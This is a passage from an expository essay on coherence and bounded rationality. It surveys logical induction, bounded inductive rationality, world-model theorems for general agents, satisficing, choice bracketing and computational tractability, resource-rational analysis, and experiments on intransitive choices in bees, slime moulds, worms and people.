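Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning from the agent. The winnings have to be measured relative to the size of the bets, because otherwise the same agent would count as a thousand times more incoherent if the bookmaker sold it a thousand pairs of tickets instead of one. One option is to divide the winnings by the sum of the most the agent could lose on each bet. The agent with 0.6 and 0.6 then loses 20 cents out of $1.20, or about 17%. An agent with 0.51 and 0.51 loses 2 cents out of $1.02, or about 2%.

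The philosopher Julia Staffel measures how far an agent's beliefs are from the nearest coherent ones. She argues that becoming less incoherent benefits an agent, but only if the agent does so in the right way. If an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, moving straight from (0.6, 0.6) towards (0.5, 0.5) helps at every step. At (0.55, 0.55), the sure loss is 10 cents and the squared error is 0.505 whether or not it rains. Moving to (0.95, 0.1) instead cuts the sure loss further, to 5 cents, but raises the squared error on a dry day to about 1.71.

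This advice is hard to follow for logical claims. The only coherent probabilities for a claim about the digit of π are 0 and 1, and an agent that hasn't worked out the digit doesn't know which one to move towards. It needs a standard it can meet without already knowing the answer.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues get such a standard by weakening the Dutch book argument so that the bookmaker's computing time is limited too. They imagine a reasoner that publishes a price between $0 and $1 every day for a share in each statement of a formal language such as arithmetic. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven statements.

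Traders buy and sell shares at the published prices. A trader is a program that chooses a trading strategy each day, based on the prices so far. Its running time on day n can grow like n² or n³, for example, but not like 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that basic logic and the theorems proven so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

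For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys a share every day. Once the theorem prover proves the statement, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only what it spent before then. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and it is provable that at least one is true, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

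Some statements refer to the market itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". This statement is true and worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worthless otherwise. No price would balance supply and demand if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices, which guarantees a price at which the traders together neither buy nor sell.

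They then construct a logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can make almost no profit.

The prices of any logical inductor converge over time to coherent values. If the price of a provable statement settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 10 cents a day. But on every day, the beliefs are incoherent. The constructed inductor gives a price above zero to only finitely many statements at a time, so infinitely many provable statements still have a probability of zero.

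A logical inductor can nevertheless reason well. Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. The inductor learns to be nearly certain, by day n at the latest, that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2. It also learns to assign the three outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1, long before anyone could run the program. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7, which is the sensible guess that coherence ruled out.

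A logical inductor is therefore a good reasoner that never becomes coherent. But the criterion guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. One could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem. They call their algorithm's running time abysmal and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. A trader with more computing time than the criterion allows might still exploit a logical inductor. So we can't use logical induction to predict how incoherent a particular AI system will be, or how much it will lose as a result.

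### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a standard for agents that must choose without being able to calculate everything.

They point out that logical omniscience can lead to contradictions when outcomes depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose an agent can take 50 cents or a box. The box pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents in this situation, and nothing otherwise. If an omniscient agent were going to take the 50 cents, it would know that the box was worth $1 and take the box instead. If it were going to take the box, it would know that the box was worthless and take the 50 cents. So no agent facing this choice can both know what each option is worth and deterministically choose the better one.

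In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

- its estimates are not, on average and in the long run, higher than its rewards;
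- if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in those tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each choice is between a known reward x and a bet that pays the value (0 or 1) of a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. The agent gets x whenever it tests this hypothesis, so it can't go on rejecting it, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will yield 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same is true of any other fixed promise below 0.5. Because the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn whichever is larger, x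 or 0.5. To do this, it must nearly always take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the known reward when x is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It therefore learns to avoid Dutch books, though it may lose money while learning. Their agent aims only for the best reward from its current choice, ignoring effects on later ones. It also receives its rewards as numbers from outside, so the theory doesn't address whether an agent's own preferences have gaps or cycles.

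### What competence requires an agent to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They mean that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

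The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state, any state is reachable from any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, then the error in the extracted estimate of p is at most

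√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. An experimenter gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then push the door 50 times, with at most k openings, or turn right and then push it 50 times, with more than k openings. A competent robot takes whichever option is more likely to work. If the experimenter raises k from 0 to 50, the robot switches from right to left at about k = 35, and 35/50 is the door's true probability of opening. Written out as steps, this goal has n = 101. If the robot always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, the error in the probability estimated this way is at most about 0.07.

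The assumptions are demanding because they cover goals that few real systems face, such as opening a door at most 34 times in 50 pushes. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that didn't fully meet the assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

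The original theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, and to environments that they can only partly observe. A robot that randomizes must still favour the better option to perform well, so its choices still reveal its beliefs. Suppose it can turn left or right, and exactly one turn will succeed. If its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible, it must turn left more often than right whenever left has more than about a 56% chance of succeeding.

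The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it can reach in one step, but nothing about the probabilities can be learned from its behaviour. A competent agent also doesn't have to know about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound in the robot example allows an error of nearly 0.005, so we might learn almost nothing from the robot's behaviour about how rare the event is.

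This is a different requirement from coherence. Savage's theorem starts from axioms about an agent's preferences and derives beliefs that fit its choices, even if those beliefs are wrong. Richens and colleagues instead assume only that the agent succeeds, and they recover facts about the actual environment. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or even believes it in any deeper sense.

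Success requires an agent's predictions to be somewhat coherent, because the true probabilities are coherent and predictions close to them can't be very incoherent. But the theorem limits each error separately. If pushing the door can open it, jam it or do nothing, the three extracted probabilities could add up to 1.1 without breaking the bound. The theorem also doesn't constrain the agent's own preferences, since someone else supplies the goals.

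## Results on choosing well with limited computation

An agent with a clear goal and accurate beliefs may not have time to find its best option. Economists and computer scientists have asked what an agent should do when it can't compare all its options, and whether its choices will still be coherent.

### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people often stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing. In *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933-1947)*, Brown (2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

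In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time, she can take the first that reaches her price. He also tried the idea on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. He had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a line that led to a clearly won position instead of the best line.

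Satisficing doesn't require complete preferences. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

If the seller knew the odds, she could calculate the lowest price to accept each day. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third day. She can expect $16,000 on day three, so on day two she should refuse anything lower. Her expected price on day two is then about $16,667, so on day one she should accept only $18,000. Simon derives the general rule, which is to accept an offer if it is at least what she can expect by waiting. But the rule requires nearly complete information about future offers. A seller without that information will start with a high price and adjust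 it as offers come in.

Deciding how long to spend gathering that information takes time too, so she would first have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Simon thought people generally don't know how much time and effort their searching takes.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by looking for the best program instead of the best way to make each decision. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if it is

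l* = argmax Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E),

where the maximum is over all programs l that M can run, p(E) is the probability of environment E, and U(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs l in E. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain it. Nor does the program have to work out that it is the best. Among the programs that fit on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected results in tournament chess, even though nobody knows which.

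One example is a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it can read an address in 2 seconds with an expected reward of 0.2, in 5 seconds with 0.5, or in 7 seconds with 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 8 seconds, the 7-second method is best. If the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected reward falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second method is then better, with an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

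The best program can also be incoherent. Suppose a robot receives two different fruits at a time and has to keep one. To its owner, an apple is worth 3, a banana 2 and a cherry 1. The robot keeps the fruit whose label comes later in the alphabet, unless it has a stored rule for that pair, and it has memory for only two rules. Each day it receives an apple and a banana 1,000 times, a banana and a cherry 1,000 times, and an apple and a cherry once.

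| Stored rules | What it does with the third pair | Owner's daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Apple over banana, banana over cherry | Keeps the cherry over the apple | 2 |
| Apple over banana, apple over cherry | Keeps the cherry over the banana | 1,000 |
| Banana over cherry, apple over cherry | Keeps the banana over the apple | 1,000 |

The first program is the best of the three and the only one with cyclic preferences, so no utility function over fruit fits its choices. Its advantage depends on how often each pair comes up. If an exploiter found the cycle and the robot also started receiving apples with cherries 1,000 times a day, the first program would lose 2,000 a day and either coherent program would be better.

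### Deciding in small groups

The robot's owner could solve the problem by adding memory, but some choices have too many possibilities for any computer to check. Someone packing for a long trip from a list of 30 items has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible bundles. If the value of each item depends on the others, she may have to compare them all. A computer that checks a billion bundles a second would finish in about one second, but with 100 items it would need about 40 trillion years.

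If she divides the 30 items into ten groups of three and decides on each group separately, she compares only 8 bundles per group, or 80 in total. But her choices then depend on the grouping. For example, a camping stove and its gas are useless without each other. She packs both if they are in the same group, but leaves both behind if they are in different groups, because each seems useless on its own.

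Economists call this choice bracketing, or narrow bracketing when each decision is considered separately. Narrow bracketing is common. The 2020 version of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* classified 68–78% of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers and only 6–13% as people who considered their decisions together.

### Camara's model

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, showed that coherent agents with limited time have to bracket their choices in some form. In the model, an agent makes n decisions, choosing one of k lotteries each time, and can combine its choices however it likes. A list of all the lotteries has only n × k entries, but there are kⁿ possible combinations of choices.

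Camara requires two things of the agent:

- it is coherent, so a single continuous utility function explains its choices from every such menu and between any two lotteries;
- it is tractable, so some algorithm can make its choices in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description.

The second requirement is generous. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would meet it, although nobody could run it for long lists.

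If there were no risk and the agent always wanted more of everything, it could take the largest amount on offer in each decision. Risk makes the problem harder because one lottery can win when another loses. Suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She can bet on heads or tails to win an apple, and bet on the same coin flip to win an orange. If she bets on heads for one and tails for the other, she is certain to get a piece of fruit. But if she considers each bet separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may choose heads for both and have a 50% chance of getting no fruit.

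With enough lotteries, choosing well becomes as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose two switches, A and B, can each be on or off, and we want to satisfy as many of these conditions as possible:

1. A is on or B is on.
2. A is off or B is on.
3. A is on or B is off.
4. A is off or B is off.

We can turn this into a choice of lotteries by rolling a four-sided die. For the apple, she can choose "on", which wins if the die shows 1 or 3, or "off", which wins if it shows 2 or 4. For the orange, "on" wins on 1 or 2, and "off" wins on 3 or 4. Each number stands for one condition, and a lottery wins on the conditions that its switch setting satisfies, so her chance of getting at least one fruit is the share of conditions satisfied. Choosing "on" for both gives her a three-quarters chance, which is the best possible.

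Anyone who could always choose the best lotteries quickly could therefore solve puzzles of this kind quickly, no matter how many switches the puzzles had. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can solve all such puzzles in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, as did 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll that Camara cites, but nobody has proved it.

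Camara constructs similar translations for every utility function that is symmetric, meaning that swapping the amounts from two decisions makes no difference, unless it has the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An agent with a utility function of this form loses nothing by bracketing narrowly, because the value of each result doesn't depend on the others. So if P ≠ NP, a coherent, tractable agent with symmetric preferences must behave like a narrow bracketer. For example, an investor who cares only about her total income would have to be risk-neutral. If she is at all risk-averse, either she takes too long to choose from some menus or her choices don't maximize expected utility.

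This result depends on lotteries whose outcomes are linked. If the lotteries are unrelated, an investor with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that her attitude to a lottery doesn't depend on her wealth, can judge them one at a time and still choose the best combination. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) includes constant absolute risk aversion among the preferences for which narrow and broad bracketing can be impossible to tell apart.

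Without symmetry, the agent can take some connections between decisions into account. Suppose someone is choosing among ten cities to live in and also deciding whether to buy each of 20 products, such as sunscreen and a winter coat. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. For each city, she can decide on the products one at a time, and then choose the best city. This takes about 400 evaluations, while comparing all the complete plans would mean considering more than ten million. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing.

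Dynamic bracketing works only if there aren't too many connections between decisions. To measure them, we can draw a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that the agent can't evaluate separately. We can then delete dots or merge neighbouring ones to get the largest possible network in which every dot has a line to every other. The number of dots in that network is called the Hadwiger number. Camara proves, under a stronger conjecture, that a coherent agent is tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. If it does grow that slowly, dynamic bracketing can find the best choice in polynomial time.

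### When incoherent heuristics do better

An agent whose real objective doesn't have this structure can't maximize it in reasonable time. It could stay coherent by maximizing a simpler utility function, or use a heuristic to approximately maximize its real objective. Camara's last theorem compares these two options.

We can adapt the proof to a farmer with 100 fields, who faces 102 equally likely kinds of weather. In each field she can sow either a common crop or a special crop. The common crop yields one sack in either of two kinds of weather, which are the same for every field. The special crop yields one sack in only one kind of weather, which is different for every field. She values a harvest at the square root of the number of sacks.

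| Plan | Harvest | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Common crop in every field | 100 sacks with probability 2/102 | 0.20 |
| Special crop in every field | 1 sack with probability 100/102 | 0.98 |
| Common crop in one field, special crops in the rest | 1 sack with probability 101/102 | 0.99 |

A narrow bracketer, who considers each field separately, sows the common crop everywhere because it is twice as likely to yield a sack in any one field. She gets about 20% of the best possible value, and would get about 2% with 10,000 fields.

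Dynamic bracketing doesn't solve this problem. Camara proves that, for a large class of objectives, including the square root of the total, a coherent, tractable agent can guarantee only a share of the best possible value, and that this share falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. Such an agent has to treat so many decisions as separate that somebody can always design a menu like the farmer's for it.

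A simple heuristic does much better. The farmer goes through her fields in order, choosing the best crop for each given what she has already sown and assuming that the remaining fields will yield nothing. In the first field she sows the common crop. In the second, another common crop would bring the expected value to 2√2/102, or about 2.83/102, while a special crop would bring it to 3/102, so she sows the special crop. The same reasoning in every later field leads her to the best plan in the table. This greedy method doesn't always find the best plan, but it guarantees at least half of the best possible value if adding more never lowers the value and each addition is worth no more than the one before.

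The greedy method violates the axioms only mildly. An observer could explain the farmer's planting by supposing that she values any gain in the first field more than everything in later fields, and such preferences violate only Continuity. Gustafsson's discussion of Continuity showed that nobody can money-pump such an agent into a sure loss.

Another of Camara's heuristics departs further from coherence. It takes any coherent, tractable way of choosing, also runs the greedy method, and uses whichever plan has the higher expected value. By the agent's own objective, this is never worse than the coherent method and sometimes better. But the agent may pick X from one menu and Y from another, even though both menus offer X and Y. For these objectives, every coherent, tractable way of choosing is therefore a dominated strategy for agents with limited time, which is the reverse of the coherence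 argument's first premise.

The results rest on three conjectures of different strength.

| Result | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| With symmetric preferences, a coherent, tractable agent brackets narrowly | P ≠ NP |
| Without symmetry, it uses dynamic choice bracketing | Nonuniform exponential time hypothesis: solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time, even with a hint of limited length prepared for each size of puzzle |
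| For many objectives, it can't guarantee any fixed share of the best value | NP ⊄ P/poly: no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, even with such a hint |

The theorems concern what happens as the number of decisions grows. For any fixed, finite list of menus, a programmer could store the best answers in advance. Critics also object that computer scientists focus too much on the hardest cases. Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) responds by describing an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases and settles for something worse in the rest. The algorithm may be sensible, but it isn't coherent, because the axioms allow no exceptions. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to keep the axioms as they are, but people who want to predict an AI system's behaviour might be satisfied with a theory that works 99% of the time.

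The theorems also do not suggest that capable agents lack stable goals. The farmer's objective is coherent, even though her choices do not fit a utility function. Someone who knows her objective can predict that she will achieve at least half of the best possible value, even if they cannot predict what she will sow in each field.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used similar ideas to explain why people make systematic mistakes. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher assumes that a mind uses the strategy h that maximizes

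expected utility of the results of h − cost of the time and effort that h takes.

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that resource-rational models can reconcile people's impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some proposals for AI alignment use this approach because the people whose wishes an AI system should follow have limited minds and perhaps no coherent preferences.

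The usual objection is that researchers with enough freedom to choose the penalties for computation can make any behaviour look rational. For example, the mail sorter's three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If each second reduces the reward by 0.05, the 7-second method is best, with a net reward of 0.35. If each second reduces it by 0.12, every method has a negative net reward, and the 2-second method is the least bad. As long as the penalty is the same for every second, the 5-second method is never the only best choice. But a researcher who sees the machine use the 5-second method can add a special penalty of 0.5 for the 7-second method, which makes the observed behaviour optimal.

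*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) acknowledges that it is easy to devise costs that make a particular simple machine the best choice, but suggests that experiments could test such costs. Even measured costs may rule out little behavior if the researcher can still choose the utility function. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) studies agents that incur a cost to learn about their options before choosing. It proves that even if we know this cost exactly, almost any feasible pattern of choices is either optimal for some utility function or arbitrarily close to a pattern that is.

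A resource-rational explanation is therefore informative about an agent only if the researcher fixes both the rewards and the penalties for effort or computation independently of the behaviour to be explained. An experimenter can do this by paying for correct answers and estimating the penalty for effort from a different task. Developers of AI systems can measure computing time directly, which leaves less room to invent penalties, but they still have to decide what the system is trying to achieve.

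Even then, the analysis may describe the result but not how the agent reaches it. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reports that people put more effort into instances that theory identifies as harder, but don't appear to decide in advance how much effort to spend. That fits Simon's view that people adjust as they go, and it means a good match between effort and difficulty isn't evidence that anyone calculated how much effort to spend.

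### What more computation changes

More computation can make an agent more coherent at the tasks it already has. If the fruit robot had room for a third rule, it would rank apples above bananas and bananas above cherries, and its owner would lose nothing. A fast enough computer can compare all billion bundles from the packing list, so it doesn't need to divide the items into groups.

For problems that require checking every combination, though, more computing power helps little. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten more items multiply the number of bundles by 1,024. If P ≠ NP, better algorithms can't remove this barrier for every problem, although they can solve many individual cases quickly and find good approximations to others. An AI system may also take on larger tasks as it gets faster. Moving from planning one warehouse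 to planning a supply chain with thousands of interacting decisions could leave it further from exact optimization than before. The limits on belief also remain, since no amount of computation gives an agent logical omniscience.

Exploiters also have limited computation, and some inconsistencies may be too hard for anyone to find. But an exploiter needs to find only one profitable inconsistency, while an agent must remove them all to be fully coherent.

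## Experiments on animals and people

In experiments, both bees and people have made choices that no single ranking of the options explains, even though bees manage to find food and people manage to run businesses. It is less clear what causes these inconsistencies or whether they do any harm.

### Bees, slime moulds and worms

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) gave 15 bees choices between two artificial flowers at a time. The flowers differed in depth and in how much sugar water they delivered. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other twelve made choices that fit a fixed ranking.

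A bee could form this cycle by comparing flowers one feature at a time. Suppose A is the deepest flower and has the most sugar water, D is the shallowest and has the least, and neighbours in the series differ only slightly. A bee that ignores small differences in depth takes the flower with more sugar water whenever it compares neighbours. But the difference in depth between A and D is too big to ignore, so the bee takes D, the shallower flower. A bee that gave each flower a fixed value couldn't form this cycle. Three bees are not many, though, and the finding depends on an assumption about how the flowers ranked. The other twelve may also have compared features one at a time, since that doesn't always produce a cycle.

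The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* explains that each part of the cell contracts faster when it touches food and slower in sunlight, and that these local reactions together move the whole cell. It can solve mazes this way. It also consistently picks the better of two options that differ in only one respect, according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*.

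*Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (Latty and Beekman, 2010) tested whether a slime mould's preferences depend on what else is available. As Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* recounts, starved slime moulds chose between a good food and a less good one, and then the experimenters added a third food that was worse than both. The slime moulds now chose the best food much more often. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option shouldn't change the preference between the existing ones, but it isn't a cycle. (The Independence axiom is a different requirement that concerns lotteries.) The inconsistency was hardly a disadvantage here, since the slime moulds chose the best food more often.

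Other species give mixed results. Bateson (2002) notes that grey jays have shown cycles like the bees', but found none in starlings offered food rewards that varied by different amounts. House-hunting ants sometimes avoid the slime mould's inconsistency, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*.

A species can be coherent about some things and not others. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that this worm has cyclic preferences among odours, and traces them to single sensory neurons in which one odour alters the response to another. But *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the same species chooses food as if it were maximizing utility, which the researchers had expected because a worm's choice of food immediately affects its survival and reproduction. The contrast fits Grace's suggestion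 that competition favours coherence mainly in how agents value the resources they need.

Coherent reasoning also appears where it is useful. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes male cichlid fish that watch their rivals fight in pairs. If a fish sees A beat B and B beat C, it can infer that A outranks C and avoid a fight it would probably lose.

Experimenters can't reset an animal between choices the way developers can reset software. The animal eats during the experiment, which affects how hungry it is and therefore what it wants. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* warns that differences in the animal's state can look like inconsistent preferences.

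### Apparent cycles that help animals survive

Some animals may choose in cycles because it keeps them alive. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal that must survive the winter. The animal uses one unit of energy each period, can store up to 40, and starves if it runs out. It can look for food in different places, and each find provides two units.

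| Place | Chance of finding food each period | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the animal has between 15 and 38 units of energy, its best choices are B over A, C over B and A over C. C is better than B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. The other two choices make sense because the animal will face the same pair of places again. If it has A and C, it can stay safely in A until its reserves are fairly low, because it can rebuild them quickly in C. If it has only A and B, rebuilding takes much longer, so it has to start earlier.

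Nobody could turn this into a money pump, because an exploiter who offered the animal swaps among all three places would make all three available, and the animal would then never have a reason to choose B.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found similar cycles in a model of an animal that gets food as fast as possible. Foods appear and disappear, and the foods on offer now can indicate what will be available soon, so the animal has to decide whether to eat a poor food or wait for something better. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that for some foods and probabilities, the best choices are B over A, C over B and A over C.

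A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, objects that these preferences aren't intransitive. Preferring A to B when more B is likely to turn up later doesn't mean preferring A to B in all circumstances. The cycle disappears if the description of each option includes what the animal can expect next. Ngo's traveller could escape any charge of incoherence in a similar way, by caring about a sunburn or a memory. But what an animal will find to eat tomorrow clearly matters to its survival, which is a good reason to include it. The models therefore show that an observer who ignores the future can mistake good planning for incoherence, not that natural selection favours agents that fail by their own standards. An observer could just as easily make this mistake about an AI system, such as a buyer that refuses a price it accepted last week because it now expects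 a delivery.

Animals can also do worse when an experiment differs from the conditions they evolved in. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports that starlings strongly preferred an option with a lower chance of food if they learned right after choosing whether food was coming, though they couldn't use the information. In the wild, a predator that knows its prey has escaped can give up the chase and look for something else, so the same preference would bring it more food. An AI system could likewise keep giving up other gains for information that was useful in training but is useless in deployment.

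### Cyclic preferences or changing minds

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people choose intransitively between gambles. His gambles resembled the series of flowers, with prizes in place of sugar water. Each had a slightly better chance of winning than the one before and a slightly smaller prize. These people chose the gamble with the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance when they compared the first and last.

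People don't always choose the same way twice, so experimenters usually offer each pair many times and look at which option a person chooses more often. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time, violates weak stochastic transitivity. Shafir's three bees violated it too.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most apparent violations of transitivity come from variation in people's choices. Suppose someone's ranking of three holidays changes with her mood, and is ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time. Each ranking is transitive, but she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her moods play the same role as the members of the company board in Bales's example.

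A stricter test can rule this out. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person only switches between such rankings, however often, the three percentages add up to at most 200%. If they add up to more, she must sometimes have had a cyclic preference.

Someone with changing moods is erratic and may never have cyclic preferences at any one time, but she can still lose money. If she pays $20 to switch holidays every time her mood changes, she may end up with the holiday she started with and less money.

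### How ignoring evidence can improve choices

In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) proposed a model of how people form such cycles and why choosing this way might benefit them. Suppose an employer scores three job candidates.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
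| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

In the model, she compares two candidates on one quality at a time and keeps a running total for each. She counts the higher score in full but reduces the lower one. Candidate A's total after step t is

Y(t) = (1 − λ) × Y(t − 1) + g × X(t) + noise,

where X(t) is A's latest score and λ is how quickly earlier scores fade from memory. The factor g is 1 if A's score is the higher of the two and 1 − w if it is the lower, so w measures how strongly she discounts the weaker score. If w is 0, she counts everything.

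Suppose w is 0.5 and there is no fading or noise. When she compares A with B, she counts A's scores as 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 and B's as 6 + 1 + 2 = 9, so she prefers A. In the same way, she prefers B to C and C to A, each by 11 to 9. Her preferences form a cycle among three candidates with equal totals because each candidate beats the next on two of the three scores.

To test this, Tsetsos and colleagues showed 28 people two streams of nine bars, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds, and paid them according to how accurately they picked the stream with the higher average. On ordinary trials, the participants were right 62–92% of the time. When the averages were equal but the streams formed a cycle like the candidates', they chose the stream that won more pairs 61–63% of the time.

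Participants also favoured streams whose bars varied more in height, which counting wins alone would not explain. The model predicts this preference because it counts unusually tall bars in full and discounts short ones. Time pressure alone does not explain the effect either, since slowing the bars to one pair per second made little difference and showing twelve pairs instead of six made the effect stronger.

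The percentages in the first experiment total only about 186%, so changing rankings could have produced them. The participants also saw each set of streams too few times for a proper test. Tsetsos and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 21 people repeatedly compared the same three job candidates. Eleven failed the majority test, and three failed the stricter one.

Tsetsos and colleagues think the stricter test misses real cycles when people also make random errors. The direction of the cycles supports this view. The experimenters arranged the scores so that the model predicted which way each cycle would go, whereas random changes of mood would be equally likely to produce cycles in either direction.

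Ignoring part of the evidence makes choices worse if the running totals are exact. But it can help if noise enters after the person has taken in the scores, because it usually widens the better option's lead. Suppose one candidate scores 7, 6 and 3 and another scores 5, 4 and 6. The first leads by 16 to 15, so a little noise in the totals could reverse the result. With w at 0.5, the lower score in each pair is halved and the first candidate leads by 14.5 to 10.5, so the same noise is much less likely to reverse the result.

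Discounting sometimes picks the wrong candidate. If one candidate scores 5, 5 and 9 and the other scores 6, 6 and 5, the first is better by 19 to 17 but loses by 14 to 14.5 after discounting. Discounting helps more often than it hurts, because the better candidate usually wins more of the comparisons. In the simulations, the best value of w was 0 without late noise and rose as late noise increased. It fell back towards 0 when the scores themselves became noisier, because winning a comparison was then weaker evidence of being the better option.

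Across all four experiments, with 93 participants, people whose totals seemed noisier also discounted more, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81. The researchers estimated both quantities from the same choices, but their method didn't create a correlation in simulated data. They didn't vary the amount of late noise, so the experiments don't establish that it causes people to discount.

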